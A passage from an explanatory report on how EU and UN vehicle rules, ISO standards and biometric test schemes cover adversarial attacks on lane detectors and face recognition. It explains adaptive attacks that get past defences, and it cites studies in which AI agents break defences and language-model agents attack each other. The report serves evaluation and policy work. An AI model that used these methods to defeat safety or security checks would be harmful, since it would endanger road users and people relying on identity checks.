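An annex lists threats that every assessment must cover. One is malicious messages on the car's internal network, the route that Chernikova and colleagues assumed. Two other entries mention sensors. One covers "interference with short range wireless systems or sensors", and the other covers manipulation of the information a sensor collects, with the example of a magnet that disturbs a gearbox sensor. The annex does not mention cameras, road markings or signs.

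A patch on the road could fit either entry if read broadly, but the matching remedies would not stop it. The annex prescribes security controls on systems with remote access for interference, and measures against unauthorised access for physical manipulation. Its recommendation for falsified driving data, to compare data from different sources, is more useful. Checking against a map or lidar data might reveal a false lane.

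Makers must also consider "any other relevant risk" and find another remedy where the listed one is not enough. Authorities at a 2022 workshop concluded that the annex should not become a checklist, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2022). Still, the regulation can be read to either include or exclude attacks that use paint on a road. It defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", and a maker could argue that paint threatens no component. An authority could answer that the definition also covers protection of the vehicle's functions, and that the annex lists unsafe operation among the possible effects of an attack.

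### What the safety rules ask for

Regulation 171 relies on the driver. UNECE (2024) says in the proposal for it that drivers are always responsible and must constantly monitor the surroundings and the system. Under the adopted text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the driver's involvement is also expected to make up for traffic rules the system can't fully follow. Makers must show the authority their safety management system every three years and report annually on how the function performs in use, according to a German paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Tesla also relied on the driver when it dismissed Tencent's stickers, but in the simulated drives of Sato and colleagues, a road patch made the car reach the lane line before an average driver could react.

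Under Regulation 157, the driver doesn't have to watch the road but must take over when the car signals. The authority audits the maker's safety documents and checks on a test track that the car stays in its lane. Makers show protection against cyberattacks by complying with Regulation 155, so whether anyone considers an adversarial patch on the road depends on the risk assessment required by that regulation.

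The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) comes closer to addressing these attacks. The original text defines operational safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards that arise without a fault. Its examples include false or missed detections, fog, shadows, infrastructure and foreseeable misuse or errors by road users. A patch that makes a car detect a false lane causes a false detection, so its effect fits the definition. The cause fits less well, because deliberately laying a pattern to mislead a car is different from bad weather or a road user's carelessness.

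The maker has to document its test scenarios, methods and results, and state that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risk. The authority or a technical service then assesses the system. Risk is unreasonable if it is higher overall than for a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations. A person would probably not follow a lane that appears only in a dirty patch on the road, so the attack adds a risk that human drivers don't face. But the comparison covers overall risk, so the many accidents the system avoids could offset the risk from a rare attack.

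Regulation 185 will require a safety management system and a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. The evidence must come from simulation, test tracks and real roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The benchmark is a competent and careful human driver. The new rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring after release than on pass-or-fail tests.

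Much therefore depends on what evidence authorities accept, and guidance on that was still a draft in mid-2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document*, 2026). In September, the United Kingdom pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no instructions for assessing them (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). AUTOCRYPT, which sells vehicle security software, says in *The UN GTR for ADS* that on cybersecurity the new rules follow the principles of Regulation 155 and its companion on software updates.

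### Voluntary standards

ISO 21448 covers hazards that occur when everything works as designed, such as a camera missing a pedestrian in low sun. The maker looks for conditions that trigger these hazards and shows, through analysis and tests, that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard includes foreseeable misuse but excludes intentional changes to how the system operates. Attacks on security weaknesses fall under ISO/SAE 21434 instead.

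Under ISO/SAE 21434, the maker identifies what needs protection, traces how someone could attack it, and rates the harm and feasibility of each attack. The maker then records how it will treat the risk. VicOne says companies widely use this standard to meet Regulation 155. The analysis can cover manipulated sensor input, but only if the analysts think to include it.

ISO/PAS 8800 applies safety engineering to AI components. It requires an argument, supported by data and test results, that the components' errors won't create an unacceptable risk. UL 4600 requires a safety case for the whole automated vehicle and an independent assessment of that case, but sets no pass mark for driving performance.

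No authority has to enforce any of these standards directly. Makers can check their own work or hire an assessor, and an approval authority may accept the results as evidence. Regulation 155 lists ISO/SAE 21434, which covers cybersecurity, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a fault, as examples of what an authority's cybersecurity staff should know.

### Between safety and cybersecurity

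Safety engineers may leave evasion attacks with printed objects out of their assessments because someone causes them on purpose, and security engineers may do the same because nobody forges a message, changes the software or gains access. The car's logs could show every component working normally while the car follows a false lane.

The two disciplines also estimate risk differently. As with the false match rate, figures collected without an attacker are almost useless for estimating the risk of an attack. Suppose a fleet drives 10 million kilometres without meeting a pattern that misleads its lane detector. A standard statistical estimate then puts the rate below about one encounter per 3.3 million kilometres. But if an attacker lays one such pattern on a road that 1,000 of these cars use each day, there will be 1,000 encounters a day.

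Security engineers avoid this mistake by rating how feasible an attack is, but the evidence for that rating is mixed. On production cars, attempts to hide signs mostly failed, while fake signs nearly always worked. A carmaker that looked only at the results for hidden signs could reasonably decide not to test further.

### A road patch in the approval process

Suppose a manufacturer seeks EU approval for a driverless shuttle on a fixed route, and an attacker could lay a patch on the road to mislead its lane detector. This attack could be relevant at five points in the approval process.

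1. **Operating conditions.** The maker describes the roads, weather and light in which the shuttle will drive. Repaired asphalt is normal on most routes, so the maker can't easily exclude it, but nobody tests anything at this point.
2. **Cybersecurity assessment.** If the maker lists the patch as a serious risk under Regulation 155, it must add protection and test it, and the authority will probably check that test. If the maker leaves it out, the authority would have to call the assessment incomplete without a listed threat that clearly matches.
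3. **Safety scenarios.** Under Regulation 2022/1426, the maker tests ordinary, critical and failure scenarios. It may well include dirt, repairs and worn markings, but these reveal little about an optimised pattern. The patch would have to count as a critical scenario, a category that includes unexpected conditions with an exceptionally low probability.
4. **The authority's tests.** An authority could lay a patch on its own track. It would first have to design one for this shuttle, using the network's weights or a good surrogate. A patch borrowed from a test on another car might fail only because it doesn't transfer.
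5. **Monitoring after approval.** The maker has to collect data on safety in use and report new cyberattacks at least once a year. If a shuttle left its lane, investigators could discover the patch, provided they thought to examine the road surface. By then the attack would already have happened.

A test before release is most likely at the second and third steps, and both depend on whether the maker recognises the patch as a risk. Regulation 155 allows an authority to insist on a test but doesn't specifically require it to. Once Regulation 185 is in force, the maker's safety case will be another place to raise the issue.

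### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, requires high-risk AI systems to have measures, where appropriate, against inputs designed to make a model err ("adversarial examples or model evasion"). If this applied directly to cars, a maker would find it hard to leave the road patch out of its assessment.

Most of the EU's AI Act does not apply directly to automated cars, because Article 2 exempts AI in products covered by certain older laws, including the EU's vehicle approval and safety regulations. Instead, the Act amends those laws so that the Commission must take the requirements for high-risk AI into account when it writes new vehicle rules. Regulation 2022/1426 rests on one of the amended provisions, but the Commission first adopted it two years before the AI Act. This duty still leaves the Commission free to decide what resistance to adversarial examples should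 mean for a car and how to test it.

### What regulators and makers say

Regulators mostly describe the problem more broadly, as the difficulty of checking AI. The proposal for a UN group on AI in vehicles says that approval authorities "lack a frame of reference" for auditing how manufacturers develop AI (GlobalAutoRegs, *AI*). The group's draft catalogue from April 2026 listed 23 risks, including data poisoning and too few tests, and a draft from May also names lack of robustness. Carmakers' and suppliers' associations contributed a list of 14 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The group's draft reference document says that existing rules may need evaluation to deal with AI-specific testing.

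Some European agencies have looked at evasion attacks more directly. A report from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, covers adversarial examples and physical attacks on automated vehicles. Germany's information security office has written a guideline on deriving and testing AI security requirements for cars, which GlobalAutoRegs' *Working Party on Automated and Connected Vehicles* lists among the UN working party's documents.

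Carmakers have said less in public about who should test for these attacks. OICA, their international association, welcomed the UN rules as a basis for certifying automated driving. FIA, which represents motoring clubs, was more cautious. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, FIA's advocacy director calls the rules the beginning of a developing framework and not "definitive validation" of the technology.

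Two proposals from October 2026 could affect whether evasion attacks get their own test. The Netherlands suggested that authorities check how a maker manages AI throughout its life cycle, which would avoid product-specific AI tests and new approvals for each model update. An authority could then ask how the maker tests for evasion attacks, but would have no standard test to run itself. Japan proposed examining whether end-to-end systems, in which one AI model handles everything from perception to driving decisions, need separate requirements. Its concerns include that outsiders can see little of how the model makes decisions and that the cause of an accident is hard to find.

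## What must face recognition systems pass before use?

Most face recognition systems go on sale without approval from any authority, unlike cars in the EU. Developers choose which tests to enter, and buyers decide which results they want to see. Banks, for example, tell developers which kind of spoofing test they require, according to iBeta's *PAD Testing* (2022), a guide from a US laboratory. (PAD stands for presentation-attack detection.)

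### Errors among ordinary people

NIST runs the best-known accuracy tests. The one-to-one test resembles unlocking a phone or passing a passport gate. It measures both the false match rate and the false non-match rate, which is the share of image pairs showing the same person that score below the threshold.

In the one-to-many test, the software searches a database for a face, as the police do with a picture from a camera. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) explains that a false positive occurs when the software returns a match for someone who isn't in the database, and a false negative occurs when it misses someone who is.

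NIST had tested more than 350 one-to-one algorithms by March 2026. Even the algorithm ranked 112th on border photographs missed only 1.08% of pairs of photos of the same person at a false match rate of one in a million, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15% of searches in the one-to-many test. Companies advertise such results, as IDEMIA Public Security (2026) did when its algorithm did well in August 2026, calling the one-to-many test one of the industry's "most demanding and operationally relevant" evaluations.

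Neither test involves an attacker, although NIST makes the false match test harder by pairing people of the same sex, age and ethnicity. A good result is therefore little evidence that a system can resist faces like those Kim and colleagues generated.

The average rate can also hide large differences between groups, because a system normally uses one threshold for everyone. NIST cites an algorithm that produced false positives about 200 times as often for East Asian women as for Eastern European women. The database held 3.4 times as many East Asian women, which explains only a small part of the gap. A criminal should find a lookalike much more easily in a group whose members the software tells apart so poorly.

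### Masks, prints and screens

ISO/IEC 30107-3 is the international standard for testing presentation-attack detection. ISO (2023) published the current second edition in January 2023. Laboratories report two main error rates:

APCER = attacks accepted as genuine / all attacks of one type

BPCER = genuine faces rejected as attacks / all genuine faces

APCER stands for attack presentation classification error rate, and BPCER stands for bona fide presentation classification error rate. If the laboratory also tests the matcher, it reports how often the whole system accepts an attack as the enrolled person (IAPAR). The standard sets no pass mark. In 2022, iBeta allowed no attacks to succeed at its Level 1 and up to 1% of attacks to succeed at Level 2.

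iBeta's tests of the iBar 600E, a device from the biometrics company Iris ID, are a typical example. Borgstrom (2025), iBeta's director of biometrics, confirmed in a July letter that all 900 attacks at Level 1 had failed. In a December letter, Borgstrom (2025) describes the Level 2 test:

1. The testers used five types of attack, made with the help of cooperative volunteers. iBeta's guide lists silicone, latex and resin masks and 3D animation as typical of this level, with up to $300 of materials per type. Level 1 typically uses photographs, paper masks and videos on a screen, for up to $30.
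2. For each type, the testers presented one genuine face, then three attacks, and repeated this until they reached 50 genuine faces and 150 attacks. They had at most 24 hours per type.
3. They counted an attack as successful only if the device displayed "Live". "Fake" and "Undecided" both counted as failures.
4. No attack succeeded in 150 attempts of each type, or 750 in total, so the APCER was 0%.

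Zero successes in 150 independent attempts would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2% at the 95% confidence level. But the attempts probably weren't independent, because a mask that fails once will tend to fail again. iBeta's guide lists ten subjects for such a test, which would mean 15 attempts per subject for each type. If each subject counts as a single trial, zero successes in ten trials is compatible with a true rate of up to 26%.

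The letter doesn't give the BPCER and refers readers to the final report. A buyer needs that number too, since a device that rejected everyone would also have an APCER of 0%. The two letters cover different versions of the software, 2.4.2 and 2.5.3.

iBeta has since added a harder Level 3, which includes custom-made, hyper-realistic masks, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta's biometric presentation attack detection testing levels up*. The first company to pass was Yoti, as Biometric Update's *Level 3 PAD test from iBeta sets the bar for biometric liveness* reports.

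Results were worse in NIST's own spoofing test. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) reports tests of 82 prototype algorithms from 45 developers on about 20,000 attack images and 21,000 genuine ones. The table gives the lowest share of attacks that any algorithm missed when 1% of genuine images caused a false alarm. Developers could submit separate functions for detecting impersonation and dodging (which NIST calls evasion).

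| Attack | Missed by the best impersonation detector | Missed by the best dodging detector |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph or screen, edges visible | 0% | 0.9% |
| Photograph or screen, edges out of view | 0.5% | 6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 5% |
| Protective face mask | Not tested | 0% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 7% | 13% |
| Undisclosed type 2 | Not tested | 12% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 13% | 62% |
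| Undisclosed type 5 | Not tested | 0% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 1.2% | 14% |
| Undisclosed type 9 | Not tested | 5.2% |

These are the best results from several algorithms, so a buyer couldn't get all of them in one product. To catch 99% of the type 4 impersonation attacks, even the best algorithm had to reject 20% of genuine images. Zooming in until the edges of the print or screen disappeared made every algorithm worse, which suggests that the algorithms rely partly on those edges. Adding up the scores of four of the better algorithms worked better than the best single algorithm on every type of impersonation attack.

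The results date from early 2023 and cover only software that analyses an existing image or video. Phones that measure depth or ask the user to turn their head may do better. The US Department of Homeland Security tested detectors in a more realistic setting. Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation* reports that one system caught every spoof on the phones tested and rejected no more than 3% of genuine users.

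The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes alternatives to passwords, certifies complete systems, including the matcher. According to iBeta's 2022 guide, FIDO allowed a system to accept up to 15% of attacks at Level 1 and 7% at Level 2. The testing laboratory had to use 14 types of attack and tailor four of them to the product. FIDO added deepfake videos in 2023, according to its *Biometrics Requirements* (2025). The alliance's *FIDO Certified Products* lists one product from the British company iProov that accepted no attacks, wrongly rejected 0.14% of genuine users and wrongly accepted 0.021% of other people. The rate of wrong acceptances, about one in 4,800, is much higher than the one in a million at which NIST compares algorithms.

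### Blended passport photographs

If a passport office accepts a morph, a photograph that blends two people's faces, both people may be able to travel on the same passport. NIST tests software that tries to detect morphs and measures how often ordinary face matchers accept both people as the person in a morph. The most recent results in NIST's *FATE MORPH*, added in January 2026, are for an algorithm from the German company secunet.

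In a 2026 update, Mei Ngan of NIST showed that leading developers had sharply cut their matchers' overall miss rates in seven years, but the matchers remained about as vulnerable to morphs as before. A good matcher recognises a person despite differences between photographs, and a morph contains features of both people it combines.

Detectors have improved more. One of the best would catch roughly 72% of morphs while flagging one genuine photograph in 100, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*. If a passport office received a million photographs, 100 of them morphs, the detector would catch about 72 morphs and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Ngan therefore suggests running detectors in the background at first and investigating flagged cases afterwards. Detectors that use only the suspect photograph still perform poorly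 on morphs made in new ways.

In *Considerations for Implementing Morph Detection in Operations*, Ngan and Grother (2025) judge some morph detectors accurate enough to be useful, but note that an office can greatly reduce the threat by using only photographs taken in a way it can trust. If an official takes the picture in person, the applicant cannot submit a morph.

### Injected video

Injection attacks fall outside ISO/IEC 30107-3 because nobody presents anything to the camera. CEN, the European standards body, published a separate specification for them in November 2024, CEN/TS 18099, *Biometric data injection attack detection*. According to BSI, the British standards body, the specification also requires tests with genuine users but leaves presentation attacks to the ISO standard.

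ISO is still preparing an international standard, ISO/IEC 25456, and plans to publish it in 2027. It circulated a first working draft in April 2025 (ISO, 2025). The standard builds on the European text and will probably grade attacks by difficulty, according to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*. ISO has also approved work on ISO/IEC 26655, a standard for testing deepfake detection.

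Laboratories already test products against the European specification. iBeta began in June 2026, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026). iProov (2026) says its product passed at another laboratory, Ingenium, while rejecting 1.3% of genuine users. The specification allows up to 15%.

A detector that recognises false video by its source should stop both face swaps and photographs altered by A³GN, because it doesn't depend on what the picture shows. Liveness and deepfake detectors do, and a panel of developers, a laboratory and an analyst agreed that these detectors can't stop injection attacks, according to Biometric Update's *IAD procurement, testing and deployment criteria clarified by expert panel*.

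### Do the test sets contain optimised patterns?

The ISO definition of a presentation attack, which NIST quotes, is broad enough to cover printed glasses optimised against a matcher. But iBeta doesn't include such glasses in its list of typical attacks, and they aren't among the three types of attack that NIST disclosed, though they might be among the six it kept secret. FIDO's rule on tailored attacks could cover them but doesn't name them.

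Even if NIST's archive contains such glasses, the test would give little evidence of how well a pair tailored to one algorithm works. All 82 algorithms received the same stored images, so nobody could have optimised a pattern against each one. A test of liveness alone would also leave out the matcher, the component that the pattern attacks.

Testing bodies and vendors argue that their schemes cover the attacks criminals use and are updated as new ones appear. After NIST's 2023 test, Biometric Update's *Biometric presentation attack detection shows maturity in NIST evaluation* concluded that businesses using the best software could be confident of catching most spoofs. The recorded fraud cases partly support the claim that the schemes cover criminals' attacks, since none involved an optimised pattern.

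Researchers object that a detector can do well on familiar attacks and fail on others. Ma (2025) argues in *UniAttackData Unified Physical Digital Attack Detection Challenge* that training datasets cover too few types of attack for detectors to work reliably in real use. The challenge used 54 types, compared with five or six at each of iBeta's first two levels. NIST's *GenAI* reports that the performance of deepfake detectors drops by 45–50% between academic tests and real use.

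The history of injection attacks also counts against the vendors' argument. Germany's federal cybersecurity agency was examining these attacks in 2021, but Europe had no specification for testing against them until late 2024. Until then, a product could pass every presentation-attack test and still be vulnerable to injection through a virtual camera. Test schemes therefore lag several years behind criminals' methods, and a pass is good evidence only about the kinds of attack the laboratory tried.

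### The EU's robustness duty

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which requires protection against adversarial examples, applies directly to some face recognition systems. It also requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure throughout their life, and providers to state accuracy figures in the instructions for use. It doesn't set the size of perturbation a system must withstand or a maximum success rate for attacks.

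Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, which include emotion recognition, sorting people by sensitive characteristics, and remote biometric identification. Remote biometric identification means identifying people without their active involvement, usually at a distance, by searching a database. The Act bans police from using live remote identification in public places, with narrow exceptions, and treats the permitted uses as high-risk.

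The same annex exempts biometric verification used only to confirm that someone is who they claim to be. This takes most phone unlocking, bank sign-ups and passport gates out of the biometric category. The duty therefore covers systems that a wanted person would try to evade, but generally not those that a thief would try to fool by impersonating a customer. Nearly all recorded fraud cases involved systems of the second kind.

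An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duty for the listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

The European standards bodies missed their original April 2025 deadline for the supporting standards, which was one of the Commission's main reasons for proposing the postponement. They have been drafting prEN 18282, a standard on the cybersecurity of AI systems, to specify Article 15's requirements more precisely. CEN/TS 18099 doesn't fill the gap, because it covers only injection attacks and is a technical specification, not a full European standard.

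The delay affects who checks a system. If a provider of remote biometric identification follows the Act's harmonised standards, it may assess its own product. Without such standards, it must use an outside assessor, which must run its own tests if the provider's are inadequate. For police and immigration systems, a public authority acts as the assessor. Finished standards could therefore make the requirements clearer but lead to fewer outside checks.

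### Banks, borders and police elsewhere

US and UK banks must verify their customers' identities, but neither country's law prescribes a biometric test. The US rule requires procedures that give the bank a reasonable belief that it knows who the customer is. Under the UK's money laundering regulations, an electronic identity check must be secure from fraud and misuse. A bank could use an ISO or FIDO result as evidence, or rely on something else.

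NIST's digital identity guidelines give US federal agencies more specific guidance. iProov (2025) describes new controls against injection attacks and forged media as the most significant change in the latest version, SP 800-63-4. iProov sells such controls.

China's rules on face recognition, in force since June 2025, apply across many sectors. An organisation must assess the impact on personal information before it uses the technology, and must register with the authorities once it stores the faces of 100,000 people. The rules require security measures such as encryption and intrusion detection, but they set no maximum error rate and don't require a test against spoofing.

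Legal requirements for face recognition at borders have mostly dealt with unequal accuracy. In 2018, the US Congress told the agencies expanding face recognition at airports to report on how they would find and deal with matching errors related to race, gender or age. In the UK, public bodies must consider whether their actions discriminate, and this includes the Home Office, which runs the passport gates.

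That equality duty became almost a testing duty for police in 2020, when the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had broken the law by failing to check whether its live face recognition software was biased by race or sex. The National Physical Laboratory later tested the software for that force and London's Metropolitan Police. At one recommended setting, the software recognised 89% of the volunteers on the watchlist and raised a false alert for about one passer-by in 6,000.

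The US has no nationwide testing requirement for face recognition software used by police, but Virginia requires its police to use software that has passed NIST's otherwise voluntary evaluation. The software must have found at least 98% of true matches in a relevant NIST test and must perform about equally well across demographic groups. An algorithm could meet both conditions and still miss a suspect wearing glasses designed to fool it.

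## What should a test before release measure?

The claim that a system "resists adversarial examples" can't be tested unless it specifies the attacker's limits. An attacker without limits could replace the whole picture, which would defeat any system, and a maker who chose the limits after the test could always call the claim true. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) therefore ask for a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide for researchers who build defences. A claim about a product should also state how many tries the attacker gets and define harm by what the car or face recognition gate does, because a wrong model output may have no consequences.

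### Two robustness claims

The table gives one possible claim for a lane-keeping system and one for a face gate at a border. The numbers are only examples.

| Part of the claim | Lane-keeping system | Face gate |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | Make the car leave its lane | Pass as a chosen enrolled traveller |
| What the attacker can change | One patch on the road, up to 36 metres long, that leaves the lane lines visible | Anything worn on the face, made from up to $300 of materials |
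| What the attacker knows | All the software, including the network's weights | All the software, plus ten photographs of the target |
| Tries | Unlimited simulation, 20 practice drives, then one patch on a public road | Unlimited simulation, 20 practice attempts at an identical gate, then three at the real one |
| Harm | The car reaches a lane line within 2.5 seconds, before an average driver reacts | The gate opens before it alerts an officer |
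| Limit | Harm in at most 1% of passes over the worst patch the testers can find | At most 1% of attackers get through with the best disguise the testers can find |
| Ordinary performance | No more lane departures on unaltered roads than before | At most 3% of genuine travellers rejected |

The last row stops a gate from passing by rejecting everyone.

The meaning of the limit depends on how many tries the attacker gets. If each attempt at the gate succeeds 1% of the time and the attempts are independent, about 3% of attackers get through in three attempts. Feedback from practice also helps the attacker, as the attack on Amazon's service showed with 100 scores per target. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), a test of AI agents that browse the web, is unusually explicit about these conditions. It gives the attacker up to ten rounds of feedback,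 and where a defence raises alarms, an attack counts only if the harmful action comes before the first alarm.

Both claims assume that the attacker knows the software. Carlini and colleagues take this assumption from cryptography, where only a small secret, such as a key, stays hidden. They accept a secret if the defender can easily replace it and nobody can extract it by querying the system. A neural network's weights are a poor secret by this standard, because every car of a given model may carry the same ones. Tencent's team got access to Tesla's neural network by breaking into one car's computer.

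*Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a simulator study, assumes an attacker who has the camera model's weights but can't tamper with the other sensors, the controller or the driving rules. It also assumes that nobody in the car is watching the road, so the attacker's patch can be conspicuous.

Testers have to use attacks that the maker's claim covers. If a maker claims resistance to perturbations up to a certain L2 distance, a successful attack with a larger perturbation is useful to know but doesn't refute the claim. A weak product could therefore pass if its maker claimed resistance only to very weak attackers, which is a good reason for an authority or buyer to write the claim instead.

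### What a run of failed attacks proves

If an attack succeeds with probability p, it fails n independent times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the highest success rate compatible with n failures is the one that makes this probability 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the same formula for side effects that no patient in a small trial experienced. When n is large, the result is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

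| Attempts, all failed | Highest compatible success rate | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

In the tests of hidden signs on four production cars, 28 of the 30 combinations failed in all three drives. Three drives are too few to rule out that any one of those combinations would work more than half the time, but the tests give much stronger evidence about the average of all 30.

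To support the 1% limit for one road patch, testers need 299 passes without harm, or about 470 if the patch succeeds once. The passes also have to be independent. Three hundred passes on one sunny afternoon provide little evidence about the patch's effect at dusk or on a worn road.

Drug regulators use this "rule of three" for unobserved side effects, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, and the biometric testing standard ISO/IEC 19795-1 lists it in its contents (BSI, 2006). But the rule applies only to conditions like those in the test. In *Fundamental Issues in Biometric Performance Testing*, Wayman, Possolo and Mansfield recall that specialists were asking in 1994 why biometric systems performed so differently in the field, often by orders of magnitude.

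### Why a larger sample doesn't stop a search

The formula gives an upper limit on the average success rate of attacks like those in the sample, but an attacker needs only one attack that works. Suppose that ten out of a million printable patches make a car leave its lane every time. A tester who tries 3,000 at random has only a 3% chance of finding one of the ten. If none of the 3,000 works, the tester can correctly report a success rate below 0.1% for random patches. An attacker who uses the network's gradient to guide the search may still find one of the ten quickly.

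In a more extreme example from Carlini and colleagues, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure that occurs once in a billion random cases.

The same problem affects the false match rate. According to the change log in the FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2023), a 2017 draft replaced the term "active impostor attempt" with "zero-effort impostor attempt". The new term makes clear that tests of this rate involve no real attacker.

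Running several known attacks helps, but the tester should count every image on which at least one attack succeeds, rather than average the attacks' success rates. If four attacks each fool a model on a different 10% of images, their average success rate is 10%, but an attacker who picks the best one for each image succeeds on 40%. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) found a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness when testing leading image classifiers against several kinds of perturbation.

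The choice of attacker can matter as much as the choice of defence. In *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), language models attacked one another's agents. When Anthropic's Opus defended, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 3 of 105 contests and another copy of Opus succeeded in 15. A tester who used only GPT-5.4 would have reported about a fifth of the success rate found with Opus as the attacker.

### Designing the attack around the defence

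In an adaptive evaluation, the tester studies the finished defence and then designs attacks to defeat it. Feature squeezing, which raises an alarm when a simplified copy of the picture gives a different steering angle, is a convenient example. An ordinary attack changes the angle for the original much more than the angle for the copy. An adaptive tester would instead look for the perturbation σ that maximises

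F(x + σ) − λ · |F(x + σ) − F(s(x + σ))|,

where F is the predicted angle, s simplifies the picture and λ sets how heavily the search penalises a difference that could raise the alarm. Simplifying by rounding the colours leaves no useful gradient. The tester can get around this by rounding as usual when running the network but ignoring the rounding when computing the gradient. This technique comes from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), which defeated seven defences accepted at a leading conference that year.

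By 2020 nearly every new defence came with some adaptive testing by its own developers, but this testing was often inadequate. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues tested 13 defences from three leading machine-learning conferences and defeated all of them. Most turned out to add no protection. The developers had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own.

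One of the 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues attacked keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image then makes the network's output jump, so the gradient no longer points towards an adversarial example. The adversarial examples still exist, and a tester can search for them with another method. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques for any of the 13, and their attacks were simpler than the ones the developers had tried.

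The 13 defences were chosen to illustrate different ideas, so the failure of all 13 doesn't mean that every defence fails. Adversarial training has held up better under adaptive attack, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026). These evaluations also tested research models, and no comparable series exists for cars or face-recognition gates.

Testers also need to check their own attacks. Carlini and colleagues recommend confirming that the success rate rises with the size of the perturbation and reaches 100% when there is no limit. An attack that fails even when it can change every pixel completely is faulty. They also warn against treating their checklist as a pass-or-fail test, because a useless defence could satisfy every item. A useless defence could also pass a standard for cars or gates that named a fixed set of attacks. The standard could instead specify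 the testers' access, skills and time.

### AI agents as testers

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks could not be automated, because each defence needed its own attack. AI agents have since done part of this work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can break published image defences when given their code. With their results combined, the agents broke 87% of the defences that researchers had rewritten as clean teaching exercises, but only 37% of those in their original code. Of the single models named in the paper's summary, Claude Opus 4 did best, breaking 30% of the originals, while the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 13%.

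An earlier version of *AutoAdvExBench* counts a defence as broken if the attack cuts the model's accuracy to less than half its normal level. It also records where the agents got stuck. Of the 51 original defences, the best agent got 31 running in a usable form, computed gradients for 22 and broke 11. No agent broke any of the 16 that used one outdated software library. The cost was $0.51 to $3.74 per defence.

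A maker can give an authorised tester working, documented code, so the 87% figure may better indicate what such a tester could achieve. Both figures are from 2025, and newer models would probably do better.

*ARMOR* (Lee, Korgialas and colleagues, 2026) used agents to combine three attacks on deepfake detectors, which some face recognition systems use to reject false video. The agents adjusted the attacks for each of 710 fake images. The combined attacks fooled both surrogate models every time and a third model 39.6% of the time, compared with 19.6% for a standard fixed attack. Lee and colleagues call the third model "blind", but their method used its confidence scores to choose among combinations, so this isn't a pure test of transfer.

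In *Claudini* (2026), agents wrote attack algorithms that beat more than 30 existing ones against language models. The paper argues that automated search should be the minimum for testing any defence. Benaharon, Zhang and colleagues applied a similar idea to driving software in *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026). Their coding agents took turns writing attacks and defences for eight generations. The defending agent found ways to recover from particular attacks but never achieved lasting robustness.

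### Updates, access and disclosure

The results of an adaptive evaluation apply only to the version of the defence that was tested. Testers can easily rerun the old attacks after an update, but passing them is weak evidence that the new version is secure. Sato and colleagues' road patches failed 37% of the time against other versions of OpenPilot's lane detector, which a maker could have mistaken for better security. A maker also cannot assume that newer software is safer. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that the robustness of language models sometimes rose and sometimes fell between versions.

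Repeating every road test for every update would be impractical. A maker could instead rerun old attacks for each update, search for new ones in simulation whenever the network's weights change, and repeat the physical tests after a camera change or major redesign.

Outside testers need the model's weights, or at least its scores, to search properly for inputs that fool it. Resistance to a white-box attack, which uses the weights, implies resistance to a weaker black-box attack, which uses only the model's outputs. Resistance to the black-box attack doesn't imply resistance to the white-box one. Testers without access have to develop attacks on a surrogate model and hope they also work on the target. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) finds that researchers have no standard way to evaluate such attacks, so a failed attack could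 reflect a poor surrogate or a poor method rather than a robust model.

Testers can't always run a defence from its published code. *AutoAdvExBench* selected 211 papers with public code and got the defences in only 46 of them to run. A maker could avoid this problem, without publishing its model, by giving accredited testers a working copy under a confidentiality agreement.

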